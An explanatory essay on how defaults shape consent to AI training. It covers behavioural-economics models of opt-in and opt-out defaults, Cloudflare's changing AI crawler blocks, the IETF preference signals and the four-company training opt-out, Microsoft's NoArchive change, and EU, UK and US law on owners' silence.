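Turning sharing on by default does users more than twice as much harm in total as leaving it off. Following the majority would still mean turning it on, because most users prefer sharing. So would minimising opt-outs, because 8% of users change the setting when sharing is on and 12% when it is off. Leaving sharing off gives more people the wrong setting, but does each of them much less harm. At these levels of harm, sharing would have to suit more than 79% of users before turning it on became the better default.

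The majority rule works when almost all users check the setting. If everyone checked, the only loss would be the effort of changing it, which averages 0.4 with sharing on by default and 0.6 with sharing off. Sharing on becomes the better default only if more than 96% of users check.

The forced choice is only slightly better than turning sharing off, and asking users twice makes it the worse option. If users in both groups pick the wrong option equally often, each percentage point of errors adds 0.11 to the average loss, so an error rate of about 5% eliminates the advantage. Users might make fewer careless errors than that when they answer once during sign-up, but approval fatigue makes this much less likely with permission prompts.

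A company choosing a real default would not know these numbers. It could find out how many users change the setting, but the harm from unwanted sharing is harder to measure and varies greatly from person to person. Still, the calculation shows that someone who wants sharing on by default has to establish that most users would agree to it, and also that the harm to the others is small or that nearly all of them would notice the setting and turn it off.

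### Firms that push people out of the default

A company that earns more when people leave a protective default can try to get them out of it. The legal scholar Lauren Willis called such defaults slippery, in contrast to the sticky ones in the pension studies. One of her main examples was an American rule on bank overdrafts.

When a customer with an empty account paid by debit card, the bank could let the payment through and charge a fee, typically $30 to $35. US banks could enrol customers in this service automatically until 2010, when the Federal Reserve made it opt-in and required a separate disclosure and a separate agreement. The Fed's main concern was the fairly small group of customers who overdrew often. According to Consumer Financial Protection Bureau figures cited by Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, the 8% of customers who overdrew more than ten times a year paid 74% of the fees, about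 $380 each.

The new default held fairly well overall, with only 16% of customers signing up for overdraft cover. It was weakest among the frequent overdrafters it was meant to protect, 45% of whom signed up.

Willis attributed much of this to marketing. Banks urged customers to "stay protected" and not lose their overdraft protection, so agreeing to the fees felt like keeping something valuable. Some banks made little effort to sell the service after the rule changed, but those that tried persuaded many customers to take it.

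Firms can also make it tiring to keep a default. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar describe prompts that offer only "Yes" and "Not now", so people who want to refuse have to do so repeatedly. Suppose that sharing is off by default in the worked example, but the company's prompts get everyone to turn it on except the 8% of users who both want privacy and are attentive. The average loss rises from 2.52 to 7.32, because almost everyone loses 1 by clicking and 32% of users are sharing against their wishes. The average loss would have been only 6.48 if sharing had been on from the start.

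Regulators often respond by making the default harder to leave, as the Federal Reserve did with its separate agreement. This does little when the firm wants the customer to leave it, since the firm can make the extra step quick and easy. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar would regulate the firm's tactics instead. They would let regulators ban obstacles that make a default tiring to keep, since these tell the customer nothing useful, but would leave advertising to the laws against deception because it may contain real information. For a chatbot's training switch, a regulator could require a "No" button as prominent as the "Yes" button and limit how often the company may ask again. If the likely harm is severe, it could prohibit the practice, though this would also stop people who wanted it.

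### People who leave without knowing why

People also leave protective defaults without any pressure from a firm, as some do when they switch off an agent's permission prompts. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar argue that people who know little about their options often leave a default anyway, because someone who can leave with one click doesn't have to understand the alternative first. They call this uninformed opt-out. The term covers leaving any default, so it includes turning on a service that was off.

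Their example compares strong protection with weak protection. Under strong protection, 60% of people each lose 10 and the other 40% each gain 20. Weak protection is worth 0 to everyone, and anyone who leaves either default loses 1. If people know which group they are in, weak protection is the better default, because only 40% have to leave it.

If people don't know, they can go only by the average value of strong protection:

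0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 20 = 2

All of them then prefer strong protection, although it is wrong for most of them. If the default is weak protection, each of them loses 1 by switching. Strong protection is now the better default because they end up with the same protection without that loss.

The default also affects whether people find out which group they are in. In this example, finding out is worth 6.6 to a person under the weak default but only 5.4 under the strong one. If the effort of finding out is equivalent to 5.5, people will investigate only under the weak default, and they end up slightly better off there, with an average of 2.1 compared with 2 under the strong default. If the effort rises to 6, they will still investigate under the weak default, but their average falls to 1.6. A default that encourages people to inform themselves can therefore leave them worse off if finding out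 takes too much effort.

False beliefs cause more trouble because they can lead people to reject a default that would help them. Suppose people wrongly think that strong protection is bad for 80% of them, so it appears to be worth −4 on average. They leave a strong default, losing 1 by switching and missing the 2 they would have gained by staying. Under Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar's theory, a regulator that can't correct the belief should make weak protection the default, which at least spares people the loss from switching.

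Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar think most of the frequent overdrafters who signed up for cover were uninformed in this sense. They have no direct proof, and accept that some of these customers may have paid the fees before and still found the cover useful. British studies they cite offer some indirect support. When banks automatically sent customers overdraft alerts, charges fell by 21% to 25%, which suggests many people had been running up fees without noticing.

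Regulators can address this problem by making it easier for people to learn what an option would mean for them personally. A bank, for example, might have to show customers what they paid in overdraft fees last year before asking them to sign up again. More paperwork doesn't help, because a customer who signs an extra form knows no more than before. Public education campaigns are less promising than such disclosures, because people have too many settings to learn about and firms run campaigns of their own. Even personal disclosures may mostly help people who are already well educated. A forced choice can also prompt people to stop and find out more, but Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar warn that it loses this effect if regulators use it too often.

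A similar disclosure could work for AI training. Before asking for permission, a company could show a user several of their past chats that it would train on. A user who sees an old conversation about their divorce or blood test results would understand what they stand to lose better than one who reads a general statement about improving the model.

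## Cloudflare's decision to block AI crawlers by default

A website can use robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore the request. Cloudflare, an American company that protects websites from attacks and speeds up their pages, can block crawlers because requests for its customers' pages reach its computers first. Those computers can send back a stored copy of the page, pass the request on to the site's own server, or refuse it. About a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare, so its default settings affect how much of the web AI companies can easily collect.

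Cloudflare has to recognise AI crawlers before it can block them. In *Control content use for AI training*, Cloudflare (2025) explained that many crawlers give their name with each request and use known internet addresses. Others pretend to be ordinary browsers, and Cloudflare looks for these by comparing them with patterns in the rest of its traffic, which averages more than 57 million requests a second. It will miss some, and a block on one site doesn't stop crawlers from collecting copies of the same text elsewhere.

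Crawlers with several purposes are harder to block selectively. Googlebot collects pages both for Google's search index and for training its AI models. A site owner can add a rule for "Google-Extended" to robots.txt to ask Google not to train on the pages Googlebot fetches, while keeping them in search. A network block can't separate the two uses because it can only allow or refuse Googlebot's request for a page. Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot also combine search with training.

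### From a switch to a question at sign-up

In July 2024 Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on free accounts, a single switch that blocked AI crawlers. Its later press release dates the switch to September, when it launched tools for seeing which crawlers visit a site. The switch was off by default, so crawlers could still visit the sites of owners who did nothing. By July 2025 more than a million customers had turned it on.

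That month Cloudflare announced that it would block AI crawlers "by default", but in the body of the press release, Cloudflare (2025) wrote that every new domain "will now be asked if they want to allow AI crawlers". Reporters took "by default" literally. Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare To Block AI Crawlers By Default & Pay Per Crawl Model* (2025) described an automatic block for new customers, and CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025) reported that site owners would have to actively allow crawlers.

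The 2025 change asked new customers at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers. Cloudflare's announcements don't specify whether an answer was already selected. If none was, new customers had to choose. If "block" was preselected, anyone who clicked through without reading would have kept the crawlers out, so crawling would have been opt-in. Existing customers still had to find the setting themselves.

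### The plan for 15 September 2026

A year later Cloudflare replaced the single switch with three. Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, Cloudflare's announcement of 1 July 2026, divided AI traffic by what it does on a site:

- Search crawlers index pages so that they can answer questions about them later.
- Agents act for a person, usually in real time. They include ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, and models that operate a browser.
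- Training crawlers collect material to train or fine-tune a model.

For each category, owners could allow the traffic, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with ads. Cloudflare also announced new defaults that would take effect on 15 September.

If a local newspaper had put a new website on Cloudflare under this plan and kept the default settings, Cloudflare would have checked each page for advertising code, a technique it borrowed from ad blockers. On pages with ads, it would have blocked training crawlers and agents but allowed search crawlers. On pages without ads, it would have allowed all three.

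Googlebot fits two of these categories, and Cloudflare planned to apply the strictest relevant rule to such crawlers. The newspaper's default blocked training on pages with ads, so it would have blocked Googlebot there too. Lee and Becker wanted search allowed by default because it brings sites visitors. But under their rules, a new site that kept the default settings would have blocked Google, Apple and Microsoft from crawling its pages with ads.

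Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* (2026) reported that Cloudflare would also move existing free accounts to the new defaults if they hadn't changed their settings by the deadline. Customers who had turned on the old "Block AI bots" switch would start blocking Googlebot as well. To avoid this, they had to confirm in their security settings before 15 September that they wanted no change for crawlers that mix search with training.

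Owners who had turned on the old switch had chosen a narrower block than the one Cloudflare planned. According to Cloudflare's documentation page *Block AI Bots*, the old switch left out crawlers that mix search with training. Someone who turned it on in 2024 had refused AI companies without giving up Google search. Under the plan, Cloudflare would have treated that choice as agreement to a block with much more serious consequences. It promised to keep notifying customers, but owners who set the switch and forgot about it were probably the least likely to read the notices.

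### What took effect

Cloudflare changed the plan less than four weeks before the deadline. On 21 August, Lee announced in *Say it once* that customers adding a site could tick a box to say they made money from pages with ads. If they ticked it, Cloudflare would set training to a new option, "Disallow". Other new sites would start without any blocks.

Under the "Disallow" setting, Cloudflare writes a refusal into the site's robots.txt as a request and blocks crawlers that only collect training material, including those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). It still lets in Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot for search. The stricter "Block" setting now blocks those three as well, which it did not do before September.

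| | New site with ads | New site without ads | Googlebot, if the site refuses training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | Owner answers a question at sign-up | Owner answers a question at sign-up | Gets in |
| Plan of July 2026 | No training crawlers or agents on pages with ads | No blocks | Stays out wherever the refusal applies |
| Revision of August and September 2026 | Training set to Disallow, if the owner ticks the box about ads | No blocks | Gets in under Disallow, stays out under Block |

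Rijo reports that Cloudflare turned existing training blocks into the robots.txt rule, so Google should still have been able to crawl sites whose owners had used the old switch. It is less clear what happened to the rest of the July plan. Lee's post mentions only training when describing the default for sites with ads, which suggests Cloudflare dropped the default block on agents. But PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*, published after Lee's post, still listed that block for 15 September. Lee also did not mention moving existing free accounts.

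Cloudflare's default block is therefore narrower than the headlines imply. Judging by Lee's post, an owner who adds a site in late 2026 and ignores the box about ads allows every kind of AI crawler.

### How Google, Apple and Microsoft responded

Cloudflare had hoped that the three companies with mixed crawlers would split them up, but by September none had. Cloudflare instead set four conditions under which a mixed crawler could keep visiting sites that disallow training. Its operator must respect a robots.txt refusal of training, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show owners which pages were available for training, and demonstrate publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's ordinary search results.

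Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presented the September settings as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft, and labelled their crawlers "Accountable". The label seems to be based partly on promises. In August, PPC Land had found no major operator offering page-by-page reports on training. Southern's *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (2026) reported that Google and Apple honoured training refusals but that Bing did not yet support the robots.txt rule. Microsoft was aiming to add support in early 2027.

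On 30 October Microsoft announced separate controls for AI training and for grounding, which means looking up pages to support an AI answer. *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that sites can refuse either or both and remain eligible for Bing's search results. A day later, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the four companies would accept a shared signal.

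Cloudflare's threat may have led Microsoft to act sooner, but it did not cause everything on Cloudflare's list. Google and Apple already had robots.txt signals for refusing training in 2025. Google released its control for opting out of AI summaries on 3 June 2026, a month before the threat and on the same day that Britain's competition regulator imposed a binding requirement on how Google treats publishers.

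### What blocking has changed

Bytespider, a crawler run by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, showed the clearest early decline. Cloudflare found that Bytespider's traffic fell by 71% in the year after the one-click switch arrived. The share of sites behind Cloudflare that it visited fell from more than 40% to about 9% by mid-2025. Over the same year, the share that OpenAI's GPTBot visited fell from 35% to 29%, although GPTBot made far more requests in total. Cloudflare attributes GPTBot's narrower reach to more blocking, but it had no comparison group, and ByteDance may have cut back its crawling for its own reasons.

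Crawling for AI grew despite the default block. By July 2026, training accounted for most crawler requests on Cloudflare's network, up from about 20% in spring 2025, Search Engine Journal reported. A blocked crawler can keep requesting pages it never receives, so this growth doesn't mean that blocking failed.

In September 2026, about 17% of Cloudflare's sites refused AI training, while fewer than 1% refused search. The 17% figure doesn't measure how many sites refused training because of the defaults, just as Google's share of searches doesn't measure how many people use Google because it is the default.

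The evidence on lost visitors is also thin. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. The same research also produced a figure of 23% of monthly visits. Both figures concern news sites that chose to block, so neither predicts what would happen to a small shop under a network block. In August, *Report That Cloudflare AI Bot Blocking Prevents Googlebot From Indexing Sites* (Montti, 2026) covered a claim that refusing training bots had already kept Googlebot out. The claim was anecdotal, and Cloudflare's blocks were not supposed to affect Googlebot at that point.

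### Should an owner's silence keep crawlers out?

The best argument for a protective default is that very few owners block AI crawlers themselves, even on large sites. Cloudflare found in 2025 that only about 37% of the 10,000 most popular domains had a robots.txt file. Fewer than 100 of the 10,000 had added one in the first half of the year. Of the existing files, 7.8% disallowed GPTBot and 5.6% disallowed Google-Extended. Some owners evidently wanted to refuse AI training but didn't know they had to name each company's crawler. Small sites, without staff to maintain these files, probably block crawlers even less often.

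Cloudflare can take over most of this work. An owner decides once whether to allow crawling for training, and Cloudflare adds new crawlers to the list as they appear, which is much less work for the owner than reading about each one and editing a text file.

Mistakenly blocking training is also easier to correct than mistakenly allowing it. An owner can lift the block and the crawlers can come back, but pages stay in models already trained on them, just as chats do. This favours blocking by default, provided that the block does little harm in the meantime.

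Whether a site loses little by refusing AI training depends on how that affects search. Under the July plan, refusing training also meant refusing Google, a serious problem for a site that depends on visitors. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*, a practitioner's note on the plan, called this a trap because a setting that appeared to concern only AI could take a site out of Google. Disallow largely separates the two choices, but the owner has to trust Google, Apple and Microsoft with the pages they still receive.

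Another reason for publishers to refuse OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers is that they give up few direct visits by doing so, at least for now. In June 2025, by Cloudflare's count, Google fetched about 14 pages for each visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI fetched 1,700 and Anthropic 73,000. The count misses some visits from apps, so the real ratios are probably lower, but only a very large correction would bring OpenAI's or Anthropic's near Google's.

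Other owners want the opposite. Lee gives the example of a furniture shop that would like chatbots to know about its sofas. With its box about ads, Cloudflare attempts what Sunstein calls a personalised default, using one fact about the owner to guess what the owner wants. This works fairly well for newspapers and shops but badly for an illustrator whose portfolio carries no ads and who would hate to see a model imitate the drawings. A direct question about training, like the one Cloudflare described in 2025, would serve that illustrator better and take no longer to answer than the one about ads.

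Counting opt-outs would support a default that lets crawlers in, since 83% of Cloudflare's sites have not opted out of AI training, but that figure includes sites whose owners have never heard of the setting.

### The company that sets the terms also sells access

Cloudflare has a financial interest in these settings. In July 2025 it began a trial of "pay per crawl", which lets a site owner set a flat price per request and exempt chosen crawlers. A crawler that hasn't paid receives the code 402 ("payment required") instead of the page. This market depends on blocking, because AI companies have little reason to pay for pages they can take for free.

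A year later Cloudflare moved to paying publishers when their material contributes to an AI answer. The Next Web (2026) named the AI search firms Ceramic.ai and You.com as early partners. Cloudflare also opened a waiting list for a tool that charges agents and other visitors for each request.

This is the conflict of interest that Sunstein warned about in people who set defaults, but a company interested only in selling access would have chosen different defaults from Cloudflare's. The August revision left new sites without ads open to all crawlers, which went against Cloudflare's interest in paid crawling. Cloudflare also depends on website owners, who would have good reason to leave if its defaults made them lose their Google traffic.

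Its power over AI companies worries me less than it would if owners couldn't leave, but it is considerable.

 

Lee and Becker describe losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains as "a deterrent with teeth". Cloudflare decides which crawlers count as trusted, which count as training and what their operators must disclose, and no regulator or standards body gave it that role. *Cloudflare’s Web Crawler Flare-Up* argues that small and new AI developers will be hurt most, because they can't afford deals with publishers and didn't collect web data while access was open. The strictest-rule plan would have helped them by reducing Google's advantage. According to The Next Web, Googlebot's double role gives Google roughly twice the data access of rival AI firms, and Disallow leaves Googlebot's access in place.

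Shayne Longpre, an MIT researcher quoted by CJR, objects more broadly that as sites put up barriers against AI companies, ordinary readers face more logins, subscription demands and tests to prove they are human. Crawlers that archive pages or support research can also lose access if a site owner or intermediary does not exempt them.

Cloudflare now also writes new customers' robots.txt rules by default, to match their settings. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, objects that three settings can't express a policy for each crawler. For example, a publisher that has licensed its articles to one AI company could end up with a robots.txt that disallows that company's crawlers along with the others. Site owners can turn the feature off and write their own file, but only if they notice that Cloudflare is writing one for them.

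### When a reader sends the agent

Blocking agents raises a separate problem, because a person is often waiting for the page. Someone might ask ChatGPT to compare three reviews of a washing machine, or use a browser agent because a crowded page is hard to read. If the site blocks the agent by default, that person can't read the page the way they chose.

Lee and Becker answer that an ad shows that the owner meant a person to see the page. An agent can take the information without anyone seeing the ad, so the owner pays to produce the review and earns nothing from the visit. This matters more as agents become more common, and Cloudflare counted over 1,700% more daily agent requests in July 2026 than a year earlier.

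OpenAI sides with the reader. PPC Land reports that in December 2025 it removed the language about obeying robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT-User, reasoning that a fetch requested by a user isn't automated crawling. This argument has some merit, since fetching one page to answer one question is closer to opening a browser than to copying a whole site for training. Ad blockers also deprive site owners of ad income, yet few people would say that a company between the reader and the site should block everyone who uses one by default.

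Site owners and readers both have a fair claim, so a default that neither chose is a poor way to settle the matter. An owner who depends on ads can have good reason to block agents, but should know that blocking them also turns away people who wanted the page. Asking owners at sign-up would at least let them make that choice themselves.

Cloudflare is also testing a way for agents to identify the company behind them, so that a site could admit some and refuse others. Lee and Becker concede that this may not work for people who can't risk being identifiable. Only the site's owner can change the setting, which they can do at any time. Readers can still open the page themselves if their agent tells them that the site turned it away.

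## What a website's silence means for AI training

Cloudflare can block a crawler before it receives a page. But on most of the web nothing stops the crawler, and the company that runs it decides whether to train on what it has fetched. If a site's owner has refused, the company knows what the owner wants. Most owners have never mentioned AI, so the company also needs a default rule for sites whose owners haven't stated a preference.

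The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for robots.txt. Since early 2025, one of its working groups has been designing preference signals for AI, which are machine-readable statements of how content may be used. Companies that receive these signals can still ignore them.

### Allowed, disallowed or unknown

In *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, Keller and Thomson (2026) distinguish three things a company might do with a page. "AI training" means using it to change what a generative model has learned. "AI use" means giving it to such a model as input, for example to help answer a question, but excludes pages the user supplied directly. "Search" excludes AI summaries and means helping people find the page by showing a link to the original and an excerpt just long enough to judge whether it is relevant.

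This is version 08 of the group's draft, from September 2026, and the group has not yet agreed on its contents. A site can allow or disallow each use. The statement `train-ai=y, search=n`, for example, allows training, disallows search and leaves AI use unspecified. A company reading it records each use as allowed, disallowed or unknown. If a site makes no statement, all three are unknown.

Some owners who try to refuse will also be classed as unknown because the format is case sensitive. A company that follows the draft would read `Train-AI=n` as no preference.

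Keller and Thomson mention that a company could assign a default to "unknown", but they take no position on what that default should be. They also leave companies free to disregard an explicit refusal. A forerunner, the IETF's *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), assumed that crawlers would have their own default policies.

There is a decent reason for leaving the default open. The vocabulary has to work both where a stated preference creates legal duties and where it doesn't, and a single default could contradict the law in some places. But where the law is unclear, the AI developer decides what silence means, and it gains most from treating silence as consent.

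The draft is firmer about conflicting statements. For example, a magazine might publish a photograph on a site whose robots.txt allows training and search, while the photographer has refused training in a separate statement attached to the image.

| Statement | AI training | AI use | Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magazine | Allowed | Unknown | Allowed |
| Photographer | Disallowed | Unknown | Unknown |
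| Combined result | Disallowed | Unknown | Allowed |

For each use, one refusal outweighs any number of permissions, and a permission outweighs silence. The photographer's refusal therefore applies to training, and the magazine's permission applies to search. If the photographer had attached nothing, the magazine's permission would have applied to both. A licence can override the result, so a company that had bought the right to train on the picture could presumably still do so.

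A company can follow the photographer's refusal only if it can read the method used to attach it, and the group has not defined a way to embed preferences in image files. Even when a company can read the refusal, the search permission lets a search company train models on the picture, as long as it uses those models only for search as the draft defines it.

### The signal that four companies backed

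On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal that covers only training. Kevin Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, had submitted it to the IETF that day. To refuse training across a whole site, the owner adds two lines to robots.txt:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

The first line of a robots.txt rule normally names a crawler. In Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, it names a purpose, so the rule applies to every company that has agreed to read it. Kelley keeps the existing robots.txt syntax, so a site owner can make exceptions in the usual way. For example, adding `Allow: /press-kit/` would permit training on a company's press material.

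The working group already had its own method. Illyes and Thomson (2025) proposed a new kind of line, `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`, in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, and renewed the draft in August 2026. But existing crawlers may not understand it. Google's software ignores any kind of line it doesn't recognise, according to Sasson (2026) in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*. Kelley's version avoids this problem because only the name is new.

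Sasson also explains that a rule addressed to all crawlers does not count as a training preference, so a site that has banned every crawler since 2010 has still expressed no preference about training under the new signal. Kelley acknowledges that no robots.txt file in existence when he submitted the draft expressed one. A crawler that respects the signal can still fetch a page, but the company operating it is then supposed to leave the page out of training.

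None of the four companies had said by the end of October that it was already following the signal. Rijo collected what each had said about timing:

| Company | When it will follow the signal |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027, as it crawls each page |
| Google | Early 2027, according to its crawler documentation |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" |
| Anthropic | Work has started, but there is no date |

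OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary. OpenAI will keep its existing crawler controls, so website owners' existing refusals of its training crawler by name will still apply. Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026) reports that Meta has not committed to the signal.

The same two lines will have different effects at different companies. Google plans to treat them as a refusal of Google-Extended unless the site has a separate rule for it. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding in Gemini's answers, but not ordinary search results. Sasson found no way in Google's documentation to refuse one use and allow the other. A travel site that wants Gemini to recommend its guides but doesn't want Google to train on them has to choose.

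Microsoft's separate settings allow grounding unless the owner objects. An owner can also let Microsoft's own products use a page but keep it out of the grounding service Microsoft sells to other businesses.

### Why the signal covers training but not search

In *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026), Alissa Cooper, director of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, regrets that the signal has no matching choice for search. She points out that Google and Microsoft, which together have almost the whole web search market, could have given sites an easy way to allow search but refuse training.

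Under the draft vocabulary's definition of search, permission for search covers a link and a short excerpt but not AI summaries. That distinction is why giving permission would matter even though search engines list sites by default. Without a shared signal based on that definition, each company decides for itself which of its AI features count as search and how a site can refuse them. Google, for instance, puts its opt-out for AI summaries in its tools for site owners.

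Google argues that the signal lets owners use the part of the vocabulary that is ready while talks continue on the rest. John Mueller of Google, quoted in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026), also argues that publishers and regulators had asked for a control that works across the industry. The first argument is a good answer for AI use, which the working group is still debating. It is less convincing for search, because the group has mostly settled that definition too, at least provisionally, according to Cooper.

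The companies' argument that the signal saves work is more convincing. Anyone who has tried to keep a list of crawlers up to date would probably welcome two lines that cover four of the largest developers.

Cooper is also concerned about the signal's status. It is an individual draft that the working group has not adopted. Anyone can submit such a draft, and the IETF receives more than a thousand a year. But if the four companies follow this one and site owners change their files to match, it could become the standard in practice before the group has decided anything. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, told Digiday that this was "the antithesis" of the standards process.

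Springer also objects that, under the signal, training is permitted until a publisher refuses. Formally, a site without the two lines has stated no preference, which is different from giving permission. But Springer is right about the practical result as long as companies treat "unknown" as permission, and the signal includes no request to do otherwise.

### Microsoft's retirement of an older refusal

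Silence can also replace a refusal that an owner has already made. Site owners have for years used a tag called NoArchive to ask search engines not to show the public a stored copy of a page. *Explaining noarchive* (Rijo, 2026) describes how Microsoft began also using the tag to keep pages out of AI training and out of its assistant, Copilot. Some owners also use a related tag, NoCache, to limit what Microsoft's AI may do with a page.

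From 1 March 2027, Microsoft will stop treating either tag as an AI opt-out. Site owners who still want to opt out will have to say so again in the new form. If they don't, their pages will become available for grounding by default, and the tags will no longer keep them out of training.

From 15 December 2026, owners whose sites still have the old tags can temporarily keep their grounding refusal by recording it in Microsoft's tools for site owners. Schwartz reports that these settings expire on 30 September 2027. They help owners who hear about the change but can't update thousands of pages by March, though not those who set the tags years ago and no longer follow Bing's announcements.

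Updating pages gradually also carries a risk. Once Microsoft finds a new preference anywhere on a site, it will disregard the old tags on every other page. If a newspaper with 10,000 tagged articles starts by converting 200 of them, the other 9,800 could lose their protection once Microsoft begins to read the new settings in February.

Microsoft has some reason to ask site owners to state their choice again. NoArchive was originally about stored copies, so some owners who used it may never have meant to refuse AI, and they may be missing visitors from Copilot. But Microsoft could have kept the old tags in force until an owner changed them, since a mistaken refusal is easier to undo than mistaken training. Cloudflare handled its September change better by carrying existing training blocks over into the new settings.

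### How many sites refuse and how many crawlers comply

Only about a sixth of Cloudflare's sites refuse AI training, but refusals are more common among the sites that developers value most. In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains that supply well-known training datasets. In C4, one of these datasets, robots.txt files fully restricted about 5% of the text overall and 28% among the best-maintained and most important sources.

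"Consent in Crisis" found that websites' terms of service restricted 45% of the C4 training dataset. Many organisations had refused in their terms but not in robots.txt, the file that crawlers check. A count based only on robots.txt would record most of the refusals in terms of service as silence.

Other people want to refuse but can't, so their silence is poor evidence that they don't mind. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed about 200 professional artists and found that most had never heard of robots.txt. Many artists also keep their portfolios on hosting services that don't let them edit the file.

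Compliance with robots.txt is harder to measure. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots complied less often as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, found that the share of AI bot requests that violated robots.txt rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit benefits when publishers worry about scraping, and its count includes pages fetched for a user, which some companies do not regard as crawling.

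Abu-Fadel reports more recent data, which the AI visibility firm ScalePost gathered from more than 50 publisher properties. Crawlers from the four companies behind the new signal made about a billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% of them were for robots.txt. But a crawler may keep a copy of the file for up to 24 hours, so it doesn't need to fetch it again before every page. And 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million requests, or almost 1,000 a day for each property. Some of these publishers probably have many subdomains, each with its own file, but the figure is still compatible with perfect compliance. It doesn't show whether the crawlers obeyed the files they fetched.

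The new signal will make compliance even harder to measure. If a crawler visits a site that has banned it, the owner can see the visit in the server's records. But a company that honours the training signal may fetch the same pages as one that ignores it, and the difference appears only in the training data, which outsiders usually can't inspect. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, also pointed out that the companies have not promised to stop buying text from other scrapers or using public collections such as Common Crawl.

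### What silence means in law

A preference signal matters more where the law requires companies to follow it. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have different rules for owners who say nothing.

In **the European Union**, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone, including companies, copy lawfully accessible material for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns and other information. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their work "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material online. If they say nothing, the copying is allowed. A separate exception, Article 3, covers scientific research by universities, museums and similar bodies, and rights holders can't opt out of it.

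The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, which suggests that lawmakers expected Article 4 to cover AI training. But courts have had to decide what counts as a reservation.

In October 2024 a court in Amsterdam considered a dispute between the publisher DPG Media and HowardsHome, a news monitoring service. The publisher's robots.txt disallowed several named AI crawlers, including OpenAI's. The court did not accept this as a reservation of rights against HowardsHome, whose crawler wasn't on the list. Under that reasoning, an owner who refuses ten companies by name has not reserved any rights against an eleventh. A signal that refused a purpose, such as AI training, would avoid this problem.

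The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures in 2021 while building a dataset for AI training. The picture came from a stock photo agency whose terms prohibited automated downloading. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception, but suggested that terms written in ordinary language might count as machine-readable because software can now understand them. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, holding that the agency's terms were not a valid reservation because Kneschke had not shown that the technology of 2021 could act on them automatically.

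Under that reasoning, whether a refusal is "machine-readable" depends on when the copying happened. Current models can easily read terms of service, so the same sentence might be a valid refusal for a copy made in 2026. If courts accept this, many of the sites in Longpre and colleagues' audit that refused only in their terms would no longer count as silent. Courts could also narrow what counts as a refusal. If nearly everyone adopts the four companies' signal, a developer might argue that an owner who used anything else had not refused in an appropriate manner.

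The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers some protection, at least in Europe, against the argument that a refusal in robots.txt is only a polite request. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it commit to following robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed. Meta declined to.

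**The United Kingdom** has the opposite default. Its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, even if the owner has not objected. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out, like the European one, and called it the preferred option. Of those who answered through the online form, 3% supported the proposal, while 88% wanted licences to be required in every case. In a March 2026 report, the government dropped its preference for an opt-out and proposed no new exception, which left the licensing rule in place.

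The British default protects owners less than it seems to, because it applies only to copying in Britain. A developer can train a model in another country and then offer it to British users. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of an image generator, in London. It abandoned its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had happened in Britain. The High Court ruled in November 2025 that the model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

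**The United States** has no statutory opt-out for AI training. If training is fair use, a company can copy works for it without permission. Courts consider four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market for the original, but not whether the owner objected. In a 1994 case about a parody of the song "Oh, Pretty Woman", the Supreme Court explained that a refusal of permission does not count against fair use.

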